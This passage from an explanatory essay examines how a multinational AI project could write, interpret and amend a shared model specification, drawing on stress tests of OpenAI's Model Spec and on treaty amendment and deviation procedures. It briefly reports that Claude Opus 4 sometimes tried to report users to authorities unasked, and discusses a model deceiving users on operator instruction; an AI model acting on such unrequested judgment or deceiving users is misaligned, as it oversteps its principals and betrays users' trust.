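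Buyl and colleagues also used the conflicts between principles to work out how each annotator or model ranked them. Reward models, which score answers during training, learned rankings close to the human one. On one dataset, two reward models ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from people. But when Buyl and colleagues used those reward models to train two chatbots, the chatbots ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from people, slightly more than before the training. Delegates might therefore negotiate a ranking that the reward model reproduces but the chatbot does not follow. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) also distinguishes the principles that developers write down from those that training enforces.

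### A stress test of the Model Spec

The most direct test of a real specification is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. The team looked for requests that force a choice between two good values. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, including diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write a request for each pair, plus versions in which the user strongly favored one of the two values. In one example, the user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. After discarding failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests.

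Twelve models answered the requests: five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and used the scale to score the twelve answers. The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more counted as high. If half the models scored 1 and half scored 5, for example, it would be 2. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

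Models from different companies could disagree simply because their makers want different things, but OpenAI's five models all had the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked these models' answers against the Spec's April 2025 version. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. The table gives the share of requests on which the graders flagged answers as noncompliant or unclear.

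| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most revealing because it shows how often all five answers broke the rules. If five quite different answers all do so, the rules may leave no way to comply, whereas a varied set of answers will often include one bad one. All five broke the rules on 0.7% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

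When Zhang and colleagues read individual cases, they found several kinds of fault in the text:

- **Contradiction.** The Spec told models to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. If a risky question had a plausible research use, helping broke one rule and refusing broke the other.
- **Vagueness.** Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market. The graders found that both had failed to take "an objective point of view", which is hard to define for a question like that.
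- **Silence.** All five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defense. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing, and the Spec gave no reason to prefer either.

The team searched for hard cases, so these rates do not describe everyday use, and OpenAI has since revised both its models and its Spec. But OpenAI wrote the Spec alone and had good reason to make it consistent. A text that rivals assembled by trading votes would probably contain more contradictions.

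Where the specifications gave little guidance, the models' answers differed by company. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini models emotional depth. Under MacAskill's plan, the members' vote on which company builds the AI could therefore settle many questions that the delegates thought they had left open.

### When the graders disagree

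The graders in this test often disagreed about what the Spec required. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed cases and found that most came from different readings of the text, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated the course acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it as inaccurate for leaving out two established theories. Governments could easily disagree in the same way about a history course. No grader was consistently the strictest, so a state could not protect itself just by insisting on a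 strict one.

The voting rule among graders also made a large difference. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time when the graders decided by majority, and 49.4% of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer. If every member of a joint project ran its own grader and each could block an answer, the project might have no acceptable answer to train on in about half of such cases, leaving the members deadlocked again after they had supposedly agreed.

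Newer graders still disagree, even when they are given detailed definitions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled real conversations using such definitions and disagreed 191 times. Many of these cases involved role-play about real people, or slurs in educational material. Telling the models how cautious to be did not fully resolve the disagreements, because two models could interpret "high" or "moderate" caution differently.

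Even if everyone agreed on what each principle meant, they would still need a way to combine the principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares several methods, such as counting how many principles favor each answer, following the highest-priority principle that applies, or giving the whole text to a language model. In the last case, the model determines the order of priority and the exceptions without stating them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites research of this kind in which different methods of applying the same principles gave the same result only 73% of the time.

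### Making the wording clearer

A study by He and colleagues turned 56 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether real chatbot answers followed them. At least one model dissented in more than half the cases for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% of cases for a rule about recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment. Drafters can remove much of this disagreement if they want to.

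They tried two remedies on the worst rules. First, they told every model how to interpret the text, using methods borrowed from courts, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though the best method varied from rule to rule. Second, they had a model rewrite the rule. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the rewrite required it not to "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell by about 90%, from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale where 0 means that every method of interpretation gives the same verdict.

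Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a diplomat might see one. The first version seems to require an AI to object to torture, while an AI can satisfy the second by keeping quiet about it. If a government had fought for the word "oppose", an engineer's edit would remove the requirement the government had negotiated. Members of a joint project would therefore have to approve clarifications as well as the original text, and under unanimity any state that liked the ambiguity could block them.

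Another approach is to agree on how the AI should handle specific cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that how a model interprets an instruction to be "just" will depend on culture and language, and proposes supplementing principles with human decisions on particular cases from many cultures. States could attach such decisions to each clause, as OpenAI attaches worked examples. They would then have to decide whether the AI should name the owner of the account that mocks the president, a question the vague clause let them avoid.

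Delegates could at least find out how much they disagree before signing. Dong and colleagues suggest a measure that would suit this. Raters say whether a rule permits each of a set of test cases, and the score for a case is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. If all nine founders of a joint project agreed, the score would be 0. If eight said yes and one said no, it would be about 0.4, and a six-to-three split would score 0.89. The average over all the cases is the rule's ambiguity. (In the full method, raters also say whether the rule forbids the case, which picks up rules that nobody can apply.)

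When they applied the measure to two large public discussions, using simulated raters, they found that vaguer statements did not win broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is a warning to drafters who assume that a vaguer clause will be more popular. It is weaker evidence about diplomats, who may sign a vague clause they dislike to keep a conference from failing.

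### The case for broad principles

Broad standards can suit an uncertain future better than exact rules, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because drafters cannot foresee every case. A capable model may also be able to work out what a general principle requires. Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) by training models on little more than an instruction to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized well from it, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, but longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

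Weaker models may need a different kind of text. In the labeling study, the small GPT-5.4 Nano often reacted to alarming words and ignored the exceptions that followed them. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus, Nano flagged too much. Zhang and colleagues also cite Kyrychenko and colleagues, who found that how abstract a principle is affects how well it works, with opposite patterns in models before and after fine-tuning. The right level of detail might therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

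Models can also generalize from broad principles in unwelcome ways. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", though the company had not explicitly asked it to. He et al. suggest that a principle about reducing risks to humanity could encourage such behavior, but admit the link is hard to prove.

The case for broad wording is strongest when the governments writing it share a purpose. If nine governments all want to keep hospitals safe from cyberattacks, a capable model can probably apply that aim to an attack nobody imagined, while an exact list would soon be out of date. But State 2 and State 9 agreed to "legitimate police inquiries" for opposite reasons, so even a very capable model has no shared intention to apply. It will follow whichever reading its training favored, and a better model may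 only follow that reading more consistently.

A state that expects to influence the developer should therefore favor vague clauses more than its partners do. The partners could ask for a standing panel to rule on unclear cases before training. If the panel decided by majority, a state could lose through interpretation what its veto had protected in the text, so it would probably demand a veto on the panel too. If the panel needed unanimity, it would fail to agree on the same cases that had divided the drafters, and the developer would still have to choose an interpretation.

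## Amendment rules and the time needed to correct an error

Some of the wording that members agree on will turn out to be wrong. A clause meant to stop hackers, for example, might lead the model to refuse to help hospitals under cyberattack, and it would keep refusing until someone changed the text or the training. The amendment rule partly determines how soon that happens. Treaty amendments have taken between eight months and several years, and some errors have remained despite every attempt to remove them.

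### How fast treaties change

The UN Charter is one of the harder treaties to amend. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. States have amended the Charter three times. The amendments took effect about 20, 30 and 21 months after adoption, the last in 1973. The first, adopted in 1963, enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members ratified it within two years.

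The Charter also contains "enemy state" clauses, which exempt some actions against the losers of the Second World War from its normal limits on force. The General Assembly called them obsolete in 1995, and world leaders resolved to delete them in 2005. The clauses are still there, probably because any amendment would reopen the much larger dispute over who sits on the Security Council.

The Montreal Protocol has a procedure faster than amendment for changes that its negotiators expected. Its parties can "adjust" the phase-out schedule of a chemical it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party without ratification. In September 2007, the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the new dates became binding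 the following May. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. One such amendment, the Kigali Amendment, took 26 months to enter into force.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses **tacit acceptance**, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. It introduced this method after its 1960 safety convention, which required states to actively accept amendments, proved hard to amend. None of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to enter into force.

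| Procedure | Who can stop a change after its adoption | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter amendment | Any permanent member, or just over a third of all members | 20 to 30 months |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Nobody | 8 months in 2007 |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Nobody, once enough states ratify, but it binds only those that do | 26 months for Kigali |
| IMO pollution rules | A third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage | At least 16 months |

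If an AI project copied the IMO's tonnage test but counted computing power instead of ships, the United States could block any amendment alone.

These figures exclude the time before adoption. The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Governments adopted rules on monitoring such doors 13 months later, and the rules took effect 18 months after that.

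Tacit acceptance helps little when states cannot adopt a text in the first place, as happened with the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard and emissions charge for ships. Governments agreed on its design in April 2025. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal launch that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Adoption would have required two-thirds of the votes, but a simple majority was enough to adjourn the session for a year.

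The delay gave opponents time to reopen the design. Most states that spoke in a working group in November 2026 still supported the design, but some members objected even to formally recognizing a summary of the talks (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). In early December, the members approved a weaker text and postponed adoption a second time (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). If they adopt it in the first half of 2027, it could take effect in January 2029, almost four years after the original agreement.

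### Do harder rules mean fewer amendments?

Most research on this question concerns national constitutions. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz found that countries and American states amended their constitutions less often where the procedure was harder, and more often where the text was longer. A behavior specification with hundreds of worked examples would be long by this standard.

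Later researchers have been more skeptical. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a country's earlier habit of amending predicted its amendment rate better than its formal rules did. Germany and Japan both require a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber, and Japan also requires a referendum. The referendum alone can hardly explain why Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its own in its first 75 years.

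Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Scholars have to turn each procedure into a difficulty score, and their scores often rank countries differently. Lutz based his scores partly on how often American states had succeeded with each procedure, so using them to explain amendment rates is somewhat circular. Amendment counts are also an imperfect measure of change, because an amendment can change one word or rewrite a chapter, and courts can change what a text means without any amendment. Nobody can directly observe how many amendments people wanted but never proposed.

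Tsebelis's veto-player model predicts that strict amendment rules protect existing texts. He has since argued that a strict rule makes frequent amendment unlikely, while an easy rule only permits it. If he is right, an easy rule would let a joint project correct errors quickly but would not ensure that it did.

### How often companies revise their texts

OpenAI has announced five revisions of the Model Spec since September 2025, an average of 103 days apart.

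| Date | Days since the last revision | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | – | Rules for agents; root level placed above system level |
| October 27, 2025 | 45 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on AI |
| December 18, 2025 | 52 | Principles for users under 18 |
| August 18, 2026 | 243 | Guidance on false premises; advice for older models removed |
| October 29, 2026 | 72 | Reorganization around five values; most style rules removed |

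A specification meant to be complete can soon need additions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from early 2025, introduced a version intended to cover every reason for refusing a request. By the end of that year, OpenAI had added reasons specific to teenagers, such as a request to join in violent role-play.

The fastest documented correction restored an earlier model and left the text unchanged. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was meant only to change the length of the model's answers. A joint project could do the same if its members let the operator restore an old model without a vote, but this would not help if the fault lay in a clause that the old model also followed.

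Training can lag behind changes to a specification's text, but sometimes it comes first. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, to respond better to users in distress, and expanded the mental health guidance in its Model Spec 24 days later.

Anthropic has replaced its main text much less often. It published the first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to unfamiliar situations (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026)). That 32-month gap is longer than any Charter amendment took to come into force, even though Anthropic could have replaced the text at any time. Infrequent revision is therefore poor evidence that a company or country has a difficult amendment procedure. Anthropic can presumably change its other guidance faster, which it aims to keep consistent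 with the constitution, the "final authority" (Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*).

Both companies can revise quickly because no outsider has to agree, but this also means that no outsider can protect a clause from being changed. OpenAI's October 2026 revision lowered one root-level principle to user level and added a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even in an apparent test. OpenAI changes style advice through the same kind of revision.

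In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that before any change, Anthropic should consult Amanda Askell, who led the writing of the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly if it overrides either. States could adopt a similar duty to consult and publish objections for routine clauses, since it would add little delay and give nobody a veto.

### Comparing delay with the risk of a rewrite

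A simple sum can compare amendment rules:

*expected harm = (monthly cost of the error × months needed to amend) + (chance that a bloc removes a protection × harm from losing it)*

This is close to Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off between decision costs and external costs, with time made explicit. Suppose a flawed clause does 2 units of harm to the members each month. A simple majority can fix it in 3 months, roughly OpenAI's pace. A two-thirds rule with tacit acceptance takes 16 months, the IMO's minimum for pollution rules, and unanimity with ratification takes 30 months, as long as the slowest Charter amendment. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the chance of a bloc removing an important protection is 20% under a simple majority, 5% under two-thirds and zero under unanimity.

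| Amendment rule | Cost of delay | Total if losing the protection costs 50 | If it costs 400 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 16 | 86 | 206 |
| Two-thirds | 32 | 34.5 | 52 | 82 |
| Unanimity | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On these figures, a simple majority is best if losing the protection would do less than about 173 units of harm, and unanimity is best only if it would do more than 560. The flawed clause would take 280 months, or more than 23 years, to do that much harm. Losing a rule against helping one member spy on the others might be that harmful, but losing most clauses would not.

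This calculation favors unanimity because it assumes that everyone eventually agrees to the correction. If there is a one-in-four chance that some member holds out for ten years, the average wait rises from 30 to 52.5 months and the harm from delay rises from 60 to 105. Unanimity is then the best rule only if the harm from losing the protection would exceed 1,460.

The calculation also assumes that the clause is definitely flawed. If the chance of a flaw is only one in ten, the expected harm from delay is a tenth as large, and unanimity becomes the best rule above 56 instead of 560. Members should therefore give the strongest protection to clauses that are short and well tested as well as important.

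The 5% figure depends on how the votes are divided. In versions of MacAskill's plan that give the United States two-thirds of the vote, a two-thirds rule would protect its partners no better than a simple majority.

### Splitting the rules

Since the best amendment rule varies so much by clause, most projects would do better with several rules. The members could **entrench** a few core clauses, making them harder to amend than the rest, and let a majority change everything else. They would also have to entrench the list of core clauses and the amendment rules. Otherwise a majority could change the list or the rules and then amend a core clause.

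The Montreal Protocol's distinction is fairly clear, because a party can tell whether a proposal changes the schedule for a listed chemical or adds a new chemical. The distinction was less clear in the shipping talks, where several delegations argued that a mechanism with mandatory contributions could not go into the existing pollution annex at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). A state that opposed a correction to an AI specification could similarly claim that the correction affected the core. It would help to decide in advance whether each clause belongs to the core, and to name a body to rule on new clauses.

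On the other hand, quick changes could weaken the core rules. Suppose the specification has an entrenched rule against persecuting critics, but a majority can edit the worked examples. The majority could add an example in which the AI identifies a protester for the police, and label it acceptable. The rule would keep its wording but lose much of its effect on training. Members would need a way to challenge examples that contradict an entrenched rule.

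#### Emergency suspension

A project can also make it easier to suspend a clause than to replace it. If the operator could suspend the flawed clause within a week, the loss from the error would be 0.5, compared with 60 under unanimity. The members would also lose whatever the clause did well. If that loss were 0.5 a month for the rest of the 30 months, the total would be about 15, still only a quarter of the loss under unanimity.

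Members could also use a suspension to effectively repeal a clause they lack the votes to amend. To prevent this, the rules could end a suspension after 60 days unless two-thirds of members extended it, and forbid the same member to trigger another over the same problem. Members would also have to specify what the model does during a suspension, which raises the reversion-point problem again. Suspending permission to probe power grids is probably safe for a few weeks, but suspending a ban on attacking them is not, so protective clauses should need more votes to suspend.

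#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long an error can last, and nobody has to win a vote to remove it. If a clause lapses every 12 months and an error is equally likely to appear at any point, the error lasts 6 months on average and at most 12.

Good clauses would need the same renewals. Suppose nine members each have a veto and an independent 2% chance of blocking each annual renewal. A clause would then have about a 17% chance of lapsing each year and a 60% chance of lapsing within five years. That risk could be tolerable for an experimental permission, but it is too high for a clause that protects basic rights. Members could set expiry dates for new permissions and let core protections continue until they agreed on something better.

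### Who gains from a protected error

A flawed clause rarely harms everyone equally. Suppose State X gains 0.5 a month from one and the other members together lose 2.5, which gives the net loss of 2 used above. Over 30 months, X would gain 15 and the others would lose 75. If X has a veto, it can demand compensation worth between 15 and 75 for agreeing to a correction. Splitting the difference would give it 45, three times what it would gain from the clause. If use of the model doubled, the compensation would too, so X might prefer to wait, especially if it had a good national AI to use in the meantime.

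A party with a veto may be able to block the removal of a clause even if it did not originally want the clause. When China and Japan quarreled over Taiwan in November 2025, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo cited the UN Charter's enemy-state clauses, 30 years after the General Assembly had called them obsolete. Japan cannot get them removed unless China ratifies the amendment.

One remedy is to agree on an exception before anyone knows which clause will fail. The members could keep unanimity for amending the core but lower the threshold to two-thirds if independent testers found that a clause was causing serious harm. They would have to agree on who appointed the testers, and a state that expected to benefit from vague findings might also object to the proposed appointment process.

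If no correction can pass, the developer may change the training anyway. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 before updating the Spec, but it controlled both and updated the Spec 24 days later. A contractor that retrained a model for nine governments without an approved amendment might prevent harm, but it would also override a veto, and the model could follow an unwritten rule for years.

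## Standards adopted by majority with notified deviations

A state that blocks a clause may care only about what happens on its own territory. Some international bodies accommodate such states by letting a majority adopt a standard and letting each dissenter file a **notified deviation**, a formal notice that it will not apply part of the standard.

Since 1947, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has adopted standards by majority and let states notify it of their deviations. It now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and it is hard to imagine all 193 governments agreeing on each one.

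### One aviation standard from start to finish

Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a Council of 36 states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. Twenty-four states, an eighth of ICAO's members, can therefore adopt a standard for all of them. ICAO (2026) announced in June that the Council will grow to 40, which will raise the number needed to 27.

CORSIA, a scheme that makes airlines offset growth in their emissions from international flights, shows the whole procedure. The dates come mainly from ICAO's 2018 letter to governments, *Adoption of the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV*.

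1. **October 2016.** The ICAO Assembly, in which every member has a vote, decided to create the scheme and asked the Council to write the standards.
2. **December 2017.** ICAO sent governments a draft, ICAO's *Proposal for the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2017), and gave them three months to comment.
3. **June 27, 2018.** The Council adopted the text.
4. **October 22, 2018.** Until this date, a majority of all member states, at least 97, could have stopped any part of the standard by registering disapproval. ICAO counted silence as no objection, a form of tacit acceptance.
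5. **December 1, 2018.** Each state had to report by this date how its own rules would differ from the standard.
6. **January 1, 2019.** The standard began to apply. Airlines had to monitor their emissions from that day and offset them from 2021.

Article 38 of the convention covers the fifth step. A state must notify ICAO if it finds full compliance "impracticable" or simply "deems it necessary" to have different rules. ICAO says its standards have "conditional binding force", meaning they bind a state only where it has not notified a difference. A state that voted against a standard and lost must still file a separate notice to avoid being bound. The notice gives the exact paragraph, the difference, the reason and any date by which the state plans to comply. It also classifies each difference as stricter than the standard (A), different in kind (B), or less protective (C).

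CORSIA took six months from adoption to application, but the full process is often much slower. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025) concerns the deletion of a requirement for notices about space weather, a small change that took three years from first review to application. Changing the treaty itself is slower still. The amendment enlarging the Council, which states signed in October 2016, took almost ten years to receive 128 ratifications.

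According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated explainer, a majority of states has never disapproved an amendment. This is weak evidence that states are content, because 97 governments would have to object within about four months. Only 74 states replied when ICAO consulted on the space weather change. Many standards are also uncontroversial. One on pilot licenses passed by 35 votes to none, according to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *Report on ICAO Council 210th session*.

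### Who deviated from CORSIA

At the 2019 Assembly, Russia proposed changes to the CORSIA resolution that it had developed with China, and the Assembly rejected them. The Russian Federation (2019) replied that it could not join the resolution as a whole and would use Article 38 "when it sees fit". A list of reservations published by ICAO also includes China, India and Brazil. Any of the four could have stopped the resolution under a consensus rule, as Russia stopped stronger wording on autonomous weapons in 2026, but at ICAO they could only decline to take part.

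The European Union deviated mostly in the other direction. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists differences from 15 provisions on administration and monitoring, nearly all in category A. For example, airlines must report a month earlier under EU rules and can use only two methods of measuring fuel use instead of five. One difference is in category C, because the EU exempts some flights that CORSIA covers, such as those for scientific research.

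A larger difference concerns flights within Europe, where governments apply their own emissions trading systems and do not calculate CORSIA offsets. The Commission calls this stricter than CORSIA, and it is probably right. Airlines emitted 49.1 million tonnes on flights within the European Economic Area in 2022 and received free allowances for 23.1 million, while CORSIA would have required offsets for only about 5 million tonnes in 2024. But the arrangement lets a government judge its own deviation, and this one sets aside the standard's main obligation. European governments still report the emissions to ICAO by the common method, because ICAO needs them to calculate everyone else's offsets.

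Participation has grown despite these gaps. At the end of 2018, 77 states intended to volunteer for CORSIA, according to ICAO. Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) puts the number at more than 130 by October 2026. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025) reports that a record 128 states submitted their 2024 emissions and that ICAO had to fill in missing data for ten others. But a deviation can also expand. The EU is considering extending its own system to destinations up to 5,000 kilometers away, while the airlines' trade association wants the EU to support CORSIA instead.

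### How well states notify

Many states do not know how their rules differ from ICAO's. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) cites earlier audits in which more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that over 60% of audited states had such a system, but 80% still had trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the manuals that pilots and airlines use.

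These audits check a state's procedures, so they do not show how many differences go unreported. There is also no good count of the differences that states do report. In ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper, the Council said that the number had risen significantly but gave no total. It blamed poor reporting on frequent amendments, ambiguous wording and untrained staff. ICAO was also slow to publish differences, in some cases taking an average of 22 months after the standard began to apply. Even the EU can fall behind, as when CORSIA's second edition applied from January 2024 but the Commission did not propose its updated list of differences until March 2025.

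A state that files no notice of deviation may comply fully or may never have checked. Still, national practices seem similar enough for aircraft to cross borders safely. Fatal accidents have fallen since the 1970s while traffic has grown, although ICAO credits better technology as well as its audits. States averaged only 68.67% on how effectively they oversee safety.

The system works partly because states usually benefit from following the standard. Under the Chicago Convention, other countries must recognize a pilot's license or an aircraft's certificate only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If a state deviates too far, its airlines may be unable to fly abroad.

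### Opting out of health and food rules

The International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, give states a fixed period to reject an amendment or enter a reservation. A state that does neither is bound by the amendment. WHO members adopted a set of amendments by consensus in 2024, including a new "pandemic emergency" category, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). States had until July 19, 2025, to reject them.

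One day before the deadline, Kennedy and Rubio (2025) announced in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* that the United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. The United States was already leaving the WHO, but HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) explains that the amendments would have bound it anyway. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy rejected them on the same day.

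The US health department claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this "entirely untrue". In *International Health Regulations amendments*, Dalton (2025) told the British parliament that the WHO's recommendations remained nonbinding. The US rejection was still valid, because a state does not need a good reason to opt out.

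Neither rejection stopped the amendments from taking effect for other countries. But the United States joined the consensus under one president and rejected the amendments under the next, which was possible because the period for rejecting them lasted more than a year. A joint AI project would need a much shorter period, or it would be training a model without knowing which members accepted its rules.

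The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, shows how a narrow majority can adopt a standard that many members never apply. For years its members could not agree on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Siddiqui and Scuse, two American officials, complained in 2011 that the commission had again failed to reach consensus. In July 2012 it put the matter to a vote and adopted residue limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against.

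The EU kept its ban on ractopamine, including in imported meat, as eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reports. Codex standards are voluntary, so the EU could do this without breaking Codex rules. But the vote made such bans easier to challenge at the World Trade Organization, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012).

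| Body | How the standard passed | How a state opts out | What can make opting out costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Two-thirds of the Council | It notifies each difference | Other states may refuse its aircraft or pilots |
| Health Regulations | Consensus, in 2024 | It rejects or reserves by a deadline | Very little |
| Codex | 69 to 67, in 2012 | It keeps its own law | Exporters may bring a trade case |

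### How the right to deviate changes bargaining

Suppose the five states in the earlier example adopt a text that sets how firmly the AI protects government critics at 6. Each state can notify a deviation and use its own preferred number at home. Deviating has drawbacks, such as extra engineering or embarrassment, which a state dislikes as much as a text some number of points from its ideal. If states care only about their own users, each follows the common text when it dislikes the text less than those drawbacks.

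| Price of deviating | States that follow the text | States that deviate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 2, 4, 7, 9 |
| 1.5 | 6, 7 | 2, 4, 9 |
| 2.5 | 4, 6, 7 | 2, 9 |
| 3.5 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 2 |
| 4.5 | All five | None |

A small penalty for deviating removes the reason to block a text, but few states then follow it. With a reversion point of 3, State 2 ends up one point from its ideal if it blocks, so it would give up a veto only if the penalty were less than one point. With a penalty that small, only State 6 would follow the text. This is a good reason to combine deviations with majority voting, as ICAO does, because the majority can then adopt 6 without State 2's vote and set a larger penalty.

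The right to deviate also weakens exit threats. If State 2 would lose the equivalent of three points by leaving for a national AI but only 2.5 by deviating, it does better by staying, so it can't credibly threaten to leave unless the number is lowered for everyone. If its fallback is so good that it would lose only one point by leaving, its threat is credible again, unless it would lose even less by deviating.

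If State 9 cares how State 2's police treat people, it may object to paying for an AI that does what it wanted to forbid, and it might be the one to leave.

Deviations also let states benefit from a standard without applying it themselves. Suppose each of nine members that applies a safety check loses 1 unit of usefulness but makes all nine safer by 0.3 units. If all nine apply it, each has a net gain of 1.7. A member that opts out alone gains 2.4, but if all nine opt out, nobody gains anything.

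CORSIA limits this problem by applying to routes instead of airlines. If either country on a route is outside the scheme, no airline has to offset its emissions on that route, so a country that stays out does not give its airlines an advantage over competitors on the same flights. An AI project could similarly make a benefit depend on accepting the related obligation. For example, a member that declined a check on biology questions could lose access to the model's most advanced biology tools.

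### Which clauses can vary by country

Companies already adapt one model to different countries. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses the local curriculum. Governments have asked for more than translation, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) notes that how far OpenAI will customize ChatGPT could affect whether countries choose American or Chinese AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits most localization to guidelines and includes a promise to be open about significant changes the company makes because of local laws. This promise is roughly equivalent to ICAO's notices.

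A joint project could handle notification better than ICAO does. The operator would have to install each deviation, so it could publish an accurate list automatically. A state that did nothing would get the common standard.

Deviations work where the operator can switch a behavior on for one state's users and nobody else feels the effect.

| Clause | Who feels a deviation | Can it vary? |
|---|---|---|
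| Follow the school curriculum | Students in that state | Yes |
| Age limits for gambling advice | Users in that state | Yes |
| Help police identify critics | Residents, exiles and foreigners | Only with great difficulty |
| Be honest with users | Anyone who relies on the model | No |
| Show no loyalty to one member | The other members | No |
| Refuse to help with cyberattacks | Possible victims anywhere | Only in the stricter direction |

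A deviation from the honesty standard is a problem because all members share one trained model. If the model will deceive users in one country when the operator instructs it to, it can deceive users elsewhere under a similar instruction, and those users have no easy way to check. Training on the exception might also affect the model's behavior in other situations. The members could train a separate model for the deviating state, but they would have to pay for it and test it, and would no longer share one AI.

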